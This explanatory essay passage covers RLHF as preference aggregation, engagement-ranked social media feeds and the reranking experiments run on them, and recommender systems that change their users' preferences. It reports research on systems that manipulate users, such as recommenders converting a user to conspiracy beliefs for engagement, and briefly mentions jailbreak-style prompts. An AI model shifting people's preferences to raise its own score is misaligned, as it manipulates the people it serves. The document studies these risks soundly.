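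Asking each person two questions helps in a different way, by distinguishing indifference from firm disagreement. Suppose choices between a cheap plan and an expensive one split evenly. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may firmly want each plan. If every person also compares another cheap plan with another expensive one, firm supporters of low spending will tend to choose the cheap plan both times, while indifferent people's two choices will be unrelated. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models of preference, one comparison per person can't show which of two options a more egalitarian rule should favour. Two per person can reveal the whole distribution of preference types under mild conditions, and the operator can then pursue any welfare function it likes. To do this, the operator must record which answers came from the same person, information that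 ordinary pooling discards.

Training can also capture disagreement instead of averaging it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, using a dataset that mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A city could treat a wide range of scores for a plan as a reason to find out who dislikes it before adopting it.

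### How a model can overrule a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each option can have its own score. In practice a reward model must also score options that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from the option's features. The simplest version is *linear*, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first. The result covers Bradley–Terry training and, more generally, any loss function that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. For each such function, some set of options and people produces the failure, even if each person's ranking fits a linear formula and the data include every comparison. If each option's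 score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry training never overrules a unanimous preference.

The cause is easier to see in an example that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct with one person and a limit on the size of the weights. In terms of repairs, suppose that a resident gives traffic a weight of 0.1 and safety a weight of 1, and that three jobs have these features:

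| | Traffic | Safety | Value to the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Job 2 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Job 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Job 1 differs from the others almost entirely in traffic and appears in two of the three comparisons, so the model can reduce its loss a good deal by putting a large weight on traffic. Jobs 2 and 3 are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on traffic and ranks job 2 below job 3, against the resident's wishes. With several people, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. Where people disagree, large weights make the model confidently wrong about some of them, which raises the loss, so minimising the loss keeps the weights small.

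More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded weights. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks. They also found that training a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between options equally, all differences have the same length, and at least two people's preferences point in different directions. An operator can rescale the differences to the same length, but equal coverage is harder to get because real repair plans don't vary in every possible combination of traffic, safety and cost. Even with ideal data, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

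Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss function with a voting rule. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it first tries the remaining option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, and it accepts an option only if some linear model could place it there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule respects both unanimity and consistent majorities, provided that linear models can represent each person's ranking and the majority's ranking.

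Sometimes no linear model can express what the majority wants. The three bears from the previous section would choose warm porridge by majority vote, but a score that is linear in temperature must rank either the hottest or the coldest porridge first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow each option a small correction to its linear score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores match unanimous and majority preferences. Options outside the data have no correction, so the researchers score them with the linear part alone, after adjusting it to make fewer errors. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the adjusted linear score violated 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than one from ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training.

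None of these theorems shows how often deployed models go against a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimous preferences are rare among thousands of people. They think the failure matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For a population, the main lesson is that a reward model may not keep the properties of the voting rule it approximates.

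### Choosing by lottery

A single list of scores always produces a ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of the school, the clinic and the bridge, each job beat one of the others by two votes to one and lost to the other by the same margin. A lottery over the options is *maximal* if an option drawn from it is at least as likely to win as to lose against an option drawn from any other lottery. In this example, the maximal lottery gives each job a one-third chance of being chosen. A maximal lottery always exists, and if one option beats all the others, the only maximal lottery chooses that option with certainty.

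*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. It trains a model to produce answers that people prefer at least half the time, on average, over those of any rival model, instead of giving each answer a score. Usually the model is trained by competing against versions of itself. Adding exact copies of an option makes no difference to a maximal lottery, although adding near-copies can.

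In the example with 55 and 45 people, Nash learning would always choose A, while RLHF would favour B. If people choose without error, Nash learning would also adopt the change that leaves 40 people worse off by 5 each. It therefore does not protect a minority with a lot to lose. Its advantage is a better guarantee about average welfare.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. The table gives their results for large β.

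| | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model may choose any option | At least about β, at most of order β² | About β/2 |
| The model must stay close to its original behaviour | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |

If someone choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the worst option 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The exact bound for Nash learning is then 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average. The upper bound for RLHF without the constraint is about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%. Either method may do much better than its guarantee.

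With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee more than Nash learning does. The proof uses populations that look the same in the data. Suppose 19 people out of 100 get a utility of 1 from one special plan and nothing from the others, while 81 people get 0.1 from every other plan and nothing from the special one. With β at 4.6, every contest between two plans comes out almost exactly even. The special plan has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others only 0.081, but the comparisons don't reveal which plan is special.

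RLHF's exponential losses arise when the answers people compare differ from those the model can give. Suppose one answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model almost never produces it. The fitted scores will be accurate mainly for comparisons with that answer. Because the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, it must choose between two other answers, whose scores may be in the wrong order. If the operator selects the pairs in certain correlated ways, the possible loss has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the original model, so the exponential result may not describe a carefully run training process.

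The guarantees weaken as people become more consistent, and the bounds grow without limit as β does, because choices free of error no longer show how much anyone cares. Particular groups can also get poor results even when the average is high. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the training methods one simulated comparison per person and then used the ratings to measure welfare. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single lottery for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. Picking a coffee at random did better, at 1.12. A method that used people's group memberships to serve them different coffees reached 1.08. That remedy is possible because one person's coffee doesn't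 determine another's, so a city with a single repair plan couldn't use it.

### From language models to allocation

The Borda theorem also applies to options other than text. If a city asked residents to compare repair plans in pairs, pooled their answers and fitted a free Bradley–Terry score to each plan, the plan with the highest Borda score would win. If it instead used the answers to set weights for traffic, safety and cost, it would have a linear reward model, which can rank one plan above another that every resident prefers.

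But many allocation systems do not learn from comparisons between outcomes. ARMMAN's ranking, for example, is based on predictions of listening. An and Du argue that learned rankings and auctions also aggregate preferences. For most of these systems, though, the resemblance to a voting rule is an analogy, and nobody has proved an equivalent of the Borda theorem for them.

Asking people to compare allocations would also have problems. Most mothers have no stake in whether a particular stranger gets a call, so a useful question would have to compare whole call lists, and there are far too many possible lists to ask about. An operator could ask about general rules, such as "call the sickest first", but people may not foresee how a rule would affect them.

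Lotteries also work differently when everyone shares the outcome. A chatbot can draw a new answer for each user, so over many conversations the results come close to the average that the theorem guarantees. A city that draws lots between a school and a bridge does so once, and everyone lives with the result. The guarantee still applies, because Gölz and colleagues' proof for Nash learning requires only that the set of permitted lotteries be closed and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two permitted lotteries is also permitted. The lotteries that meet a limit on average spending form such a set. But the guarantee covers expected welfare before the draw, so residents who need the school may still not get it.

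Scarcity also gives people a stronger reason to misreport what they need. Designers of learned auctions try to limit this by penalising *regret*, the most a participant could gain by lying. An and Du warn that training usually estimates regret by searching for profitable lies, so a weak search can make a system look safe when it isn't. A city that ranked repairs by residents' reports of urgency would face the same problem, since its tests could find only the exaggerations its staff thought to try.

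## Does a feed ranked by engagement give people what they want?

In RLHF, developers begin by asking people what they prefer, but social media platforms rarely ask their users. They infer *revealed preferences* from behaviour such as clicks, replies and reposts. These only partly match *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want when asked, and they match least well for political posts. Engagement-based ranking makes it easy to build feeds for millions of readers, but those feeds won't always be the ones they say they want. Even if the two kinds of preference matched perfectly, the ranking would leave out everyone a post affects besides its reader.

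### From candidate posts to a sorted list

X outlines the steps behind its "For You" feed in the notes to its published code. The system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts that the reader follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then predicts how likely the reader is to take each of several actions on each post. The system multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

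score = w(like) × P(like) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The probabilities are predictions, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the operator's decisions about what counts as success. A company can tune the weights by experiment, for example to bring people back more often, but then it has chosen return visits as the goal. Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights. The company adjusted them so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

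In Twitter's 2023 code, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an outsider's guide to the code. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a like counted as half a repost and a reply as 27 reposts, which would make a reply count twice as much as in the guide. Twitter updated the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference. The table uses the lower reply weight to score two invented posts for the same reader.

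| | Friend's holiday photo | Insult aimed at a party's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.255 | **0.715** |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | **0.13** | 0.09 |

The predictions about the reader are the same in both cases. The insult ranks first whenever a reply has a weight above 2, and better predictions can't settle whether it should rank first.

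Operators change such weights for their own reasons. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies were the main reason people had seen "ragebait", posts designed to provoke them. X had therefore multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends. According to Bier in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, one adjustment inside the company changed what a very large number of people read, and the company could reverse it just as easily.

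Every term in the sum describes something the reader might do. Suppose a post spreads a false rumour about a shopkeeper and she loses customers. Her loss is not a term in the post's score for any other reader. If she has an account and presses "not interested", she mainly changes her own feed. The score omits harm to public life for the same reason. A post that makes each reader slightly more hostile to their neighbours can score well, because the score gives weight to the replies this hostility provokes but not to the hostility itself.

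The ranking also affects what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone, including readers who have switched the ranking off.

### What readers do and what they say

Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate the effect of the algorithm from people's own choices about whom to follow. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected data in February 2023. Some of the 806 users took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines. Participants saw the ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether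 they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the tweets the algorithm chose and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
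| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking seems to give people some of what they want. Users rated its tweets slightly higher overall, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. But for political tweets, engagement conflicted with what people said they wanted. The algorithm picked political tweets that users were less likely to say they wanted, and those tweets left them thinking worse of the other side.

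Replies are one likely reason. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about a standard list of 19 personal values, including tolerance and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to fit their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were the main way people engaged with posts they disagreed with. Someone who replies to correct an offensive claim may therefore see more claims like it. The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch, though that would fit well with Bier's explanation of ragebait.

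One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the top ten. The new timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. However, almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new timeline also made no significant difference to how users felt about either side.

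Many participants were evidently willing to say that they wanted tweets attacking their opponents, which bears on the common worry that people give respectable answers to surveys instead of honest ones. Stated preferences can be a better guide than clicks to what a reader wants, but ranking by them, like ranking by clicks, gives the people under attack no say.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could draw on far more, including civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. In a variation, when a reader wanted two tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile one first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

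What people want also depends on how a platform counts their preferences. In YouGov's poll of Americans, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. Chronological feeds would therefore win a vote, but they might lose if the platform counted clicks, because heavy users would have more weight.

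Ratings of single posts don't capture everything people want from a feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between what attracts engagement and what an ideal feed should put first. They judged feeds as a whole, for instance by the balance of perspectives, and some of their reasoning was about what *other* people should see, which nobody can express by rating a post "for me".

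### Experiments that change the objective

An audit shows what an algorithm selects, but not how a different algorithm would affect people. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile political posts cause *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded, without the platform's help.

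A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four made up about a tenth of an average feed. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the American election campaign in the summer of 2024. The extension only recorded their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved the hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

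Moving the hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. People in this group then rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more hostile posts rated those supporters 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to three years or more of the American trend in these ratings. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the real effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

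Showing people fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on engagement. People in that group liked 4.15% of posts and reshared 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group. Because both rates were lower, the experiment doesn't rule out a modest drop in engagement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two algorithms of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others each got one of the five new algorithms.

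| Change to the feed | People | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Move up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Do the same, and move down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
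| Add news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | 1,444 | −0.044 |

Choosing posts that both parties' supporters would value is an example of *bridging*, which means favouring content that people from usually opposed groups both approve of. Here a language model estimated that approval, whereas X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, rely on users' ratings.

On average, the five changes reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. People became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, and it is debatable whether the cooling is an improvement.

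The fall in polarisation passes the 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the study had ten main outcomes, so one such result could be luck. The result is more credible because all five changes pointed in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because 2.11 degrees measures warmth towards opponents alone, while 1.5 points measures the gap between the parties.

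The effects on business were small and mixed. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may not already be making the best available trade-off between profit and the public good. If a change can both increase time on X and reduce polarisation, profit and the public good don't always conflict.

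Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news and challenging stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. The researchers suggest that negative news and surprising political posts may be unpleasant, or that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Adding news produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation but also the largest fall in reported user experience, and it did not make people significantly better informed. Whether it was a success depends on whose interests the feed should serve and how to weigh them.

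The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how many others support it. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Bluesky, a smaller platform, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can write the whole ranking algorithm instead of reordering posts that a company's algorithm has already chosen. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran on 2,000 American partisans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and of very frequent posters.

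Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they were less accurate about which kinds of posts others found acceptable. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

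A feed ranked by engagement can show everyone posts that few people engage with. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Small groups wrote and responded to them, and the engagement-based algorithm showed the posts to everybody else because of those responses. A post's place in someone's feed may therefore reflect mostly other people's "revealed preferences."

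### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

All three experiments took place during one American election campaign, with volunteers who let researchers alter their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political. The analysis for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge includes 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed its extension, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed, but 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. Bluesky's users also lean left. The effects may not be the same in a quieter year, or in a country with more than two main parties.

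Other changes to feeds have had different results. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation when people were switched to chronological order. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. One explanation, which Piccardi and colleagues favour, is that switching to chronological order changes many things about a feed at once, whereas their extension removed the specific posts they suspected of doing harm.

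Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends kept sharing the same posts. If everybody saw less hostile material, people might share less of it, and politicians and journalists who write for attention would have a reason to change their tone. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure these effects because of interference, where treating one person changes the outcome of another.

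This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a whole platform. Writers who learned to provoke replies could also learn to imitate compassion, and a model that scores posts for compassion might give the imitation a high score. The direct evidence supports the narrower conclusion that changing the objective can reduce hostility slightly with little loss of time spent on the platform, and that some ways of doing it make the platform less pleasant to use.

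### Who may decide that less polarisation is the goal?

If a platform adopted one of these rankings, most users would probably not notice, since 74% of participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues reported no effect on their experience of X. But the platform would be influencing how millions of people feel about their political opponents, in a direction they hadn't chosen.

Some users could reasonably object to a ranking that moves outrage down. A group whose rights are under threat may have good grounds for anger at the party responsible, and the ranking would make that group harder to hear. Opposition to bipartisanship is one of the eight attitudes that counted against a post, but people can oppose a particular compromise on principle. Requiring a post to express four of the eight attitudes protects many such posts, but it doesn't settle who should draw up the list. Piccardi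 and colleagues took theirs from earlier research that describes the eight attitudes as threats to democracy regardless of which party's supporters hold them.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their aim raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. Their case rests partly on the claim that affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence, though they note that other scholars find limited evidence for this. In their own experiment, polarisation fell but support for partisan violence did not fall significantly, so the result doesn't strengthen the claim. If disliking the other party does little damage to democracy, a platform has less reason to reduce that dislike.

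A platform that ranks by engagement still makes a judgement about what matters when it decides how much each kind of engagement counts. Someone at X decided how much weight to give an angry reply, and users had no vote on it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that engagement-based feeds on X favour individualistic values. When people set up feeds according to their own values, the order of posts did not correlate with X's order.

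Chronological order is a choice too. It gives an account that posts fifty times a day fifty times as many places in its followers' feeds as an account that posts once. Australia's government has begun to make this choice itself, by moving to make chronological feeds the default. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes the move as a possible trial for other countries. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide for a population, but many people would worry if it went on to specify which political attitudes a feed should discourage.

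The Bluesky experiment suggests that giving users more equal influence might be an easier goal to defend. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the diversified feed only evened out how much influence each user had and involved no judgement about content. Northwestern University, however, describes the same algorithm as making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Supporters of any party could accept the principle of a more equal voice, but deciding what is toxic requires someone to judge what people say.

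If every ranking reflects values, the hidden values in an existing ranking shouldn't be kept just because they are already there. But this doesn't show that researchers or a company may substitute their own. Both the old weights and the new ones need a justification that the people affected could accept.

### Writing societal values into the score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes a general method for changing what a feed optimises. A *societal objective function* turns a measure from social science into a score that a ranking algorithm can use. For example, a designer can take existing survey questions that measure support for undemocratic practices and rewrite them as instructions to a language model, which then rates how strongly each post expresses that attitude. Piccardi and colleagues used such ratings for their eight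 attitudes, and report that the model agreed with trained human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another.

A platform could subtract the rating from the usual total:

new score = engagement score − λ × hostility

Here hostility is the number of the eight attitudes that a post expresses, and λ is the amount subtracted from the post's engagement score for each one. Suppose the insult in the earlier example expresses five of them and the holiday photo none. When a reply has a weight of 13.5, the insult's engagement score is 0.46 higher than the photo's, so the photo comes first only if λ is above 0.092.

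A social welfare function has to specify trade-offs like the choice of λ, and measuring hostility more accurately won't determine it. Piccardi and colleagues in effect set λ very high, since they moved down every post with four or more of the attitudes, however engaging it was. Milli and colleagues in effect set it very low when they used hostility only to break ties, because even a slight difference in what the reader wanted would outweigh hostility.

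Another approach lets users choose the values that determine the order of their feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a browser extension, made by Epstein's team, that reorders a feed this way. This avoids imposing one group's values on everybody. But Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that only echo people's own views, and the simulation by Milli and colleagues gives that worry some support. Epstein speculates that many people would choose variety if they stopped to think about it.

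*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* recommends controls that apply to the whole feed, show users the trade-offs between values such as trustworthiness and relevance, and encourage them to reflect before they choose. Such controls could bring a feed closer to what its reader wants on reflection. But the harm a rumour does to the shopkeeper would still count only in the feeds of readers who had chosen to care about it.

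## What if the system changes the people it serves?

The rankings in the last section took readers' preferences as given, but a feed that people read every day can change what they want. Such a change is called a *preference shift*. For example, someone who used to skip political posts might start to look for them. Because preferences can shift, a system can score well either by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please.

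Suppose 40 out of 100 readers want a feed full of politics and 60 don't. The platform introduces it anyway, and after a year 15 of the 60 want it too. A vote beforehand would have rejected the feed by 60 to 40, but a vote now would approve it by 55 to 45. The second vote doesn't show that the platform was right, because the feed itself created the majority in favor. This can happen without anyone at the platform planning it. If training rewards clicks over a long period, it rewards anything that raises them, including changes in what readers want.

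### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced.

Suppose a platform forecasts what share of readers' clicks will go to political posts, and shows more politics when the forecast is higher. The actual share is 10% plus half the forecast. From old data the platform forecasts 10%, and readers give politics 15% of their clicks. It retrains, forecasts 15% and gets 17.5%. With further retraining, both figures climb towards 20%, where the forecast matches the actual share. Readers' interest in politics is now twice what it would have been without the forecasts, but an engineer who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

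Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, and they prove that retraining reaches one under certain conditions, including a limit on the model's influence. If raising the forecast by one point raised clicks by more than one point, the forecasts in the example would keep rising until they hit some other limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that an adjusted form of retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, if the data contain a "stable signal", roughly a pattern that persists whichever model is in use. These results establish when retraining settles, but not whether people are better off where it does.

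Forecasts can also prompt actions that make them wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If a health programme forecasts that a mother has a 40% chance of dropping out, and a phone call cuts this to 20%, the forecast will look too high in the programme's records. A model retrained on those records, without a note of who received calls, could class her as low risk, and she could lose the calls that kept her in the programme.

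### Estimating a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that operators estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The operator first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer their preferences and predict their next choice. The operator then simulates the new recommender by having it repeatedly offer items to the model. Each time, the model predicts which item the user would choose and updates its estimate of the user's preferences.

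To judge the result, the researchers compare it with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, a recommender can then lose points for content the user would not have valued under these baselines.

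Nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They designed these users to choose more predictably when holding certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift them toward those preferences. The table shows how much the users valued the items they chose, according to three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
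|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

Of the three recommenders, the unpenalised long-term one scores best when judged by the preferences it produced, but worst when judged by either baseline. An operator who looked only at engagement would choose it. The penalty corrects this but reduces engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept. The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their model of the users, as a real platform would have to do, instead of on the simulated users.

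This is evidence that the method can work, but not that platforms manipulate people this way. The researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and real people also change their minds because they learn things about the world. The method also treats every change outside the baselines as suspect, which would suit ARMMAN poorly because its messages are meant to change what mothers do. An operator therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable, and the people affected may answer that question differently before and after they change.

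### Which self should judge?

Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead give a person several reward functions, one for each state of mind, and let the system's actions move the person between them.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. After three rounds his total is +100, which is higher than it could have been if the system had left him alone. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him. A system that counts only his final opinion will convert him even if there is just one round. Carroll and colleagues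 argue that recommenders trained on long-term engagement resemble the system that adds up scores. They argue that standard RLHF resembles the one that counts only the final opinion, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

Letting the earlier Bob judge would prevent his conversion, but it can also trap people. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer and draw him back if he began to have doubts. Letting the earlier self judge also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

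A third candidate is the Bob who would have existed without the system. He can change his mind, so this choice avoids locking in his first opinions. But people don't always develop well when left alone, and tutors and therapists are useful because they help people do better than they otherwise would have. This Bob is also imaginary, so someone has to estimate what he would want. That is especially hard when the system serves a large population. A feed that most of a country reads also changes Bob's friends and his newspaper, so even if he never opens the app, his views don't show what he would have wanted if the feed had never existed.

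Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. Applied to a population, the rule would give every possible self of every member a veto, so it would allow few repair plans or feeds.

Making the system less far-sighted helps only partly. A recommender that plans one step ahead has no reason to accept Bob's first −100 for later gains. But it may serve clickbait, which scores well immediately but erodes the user's trust later. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence a person if an influenced person can yield a higher average score than an uninfluenced one.

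In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging how a person's values change instead of choosing one of the person's selves as the judge. They want values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in facts, free from manipulation and such that the person could endorse them on reflection. They note that schools and health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, which many people consider legitimate. Their standard would rule out Bob's conversion because conspiracy theories are poorly grounded. It is harder to apply to political opinions, because someone would have to decide which beliefs are well grounded, and people disagree about that.

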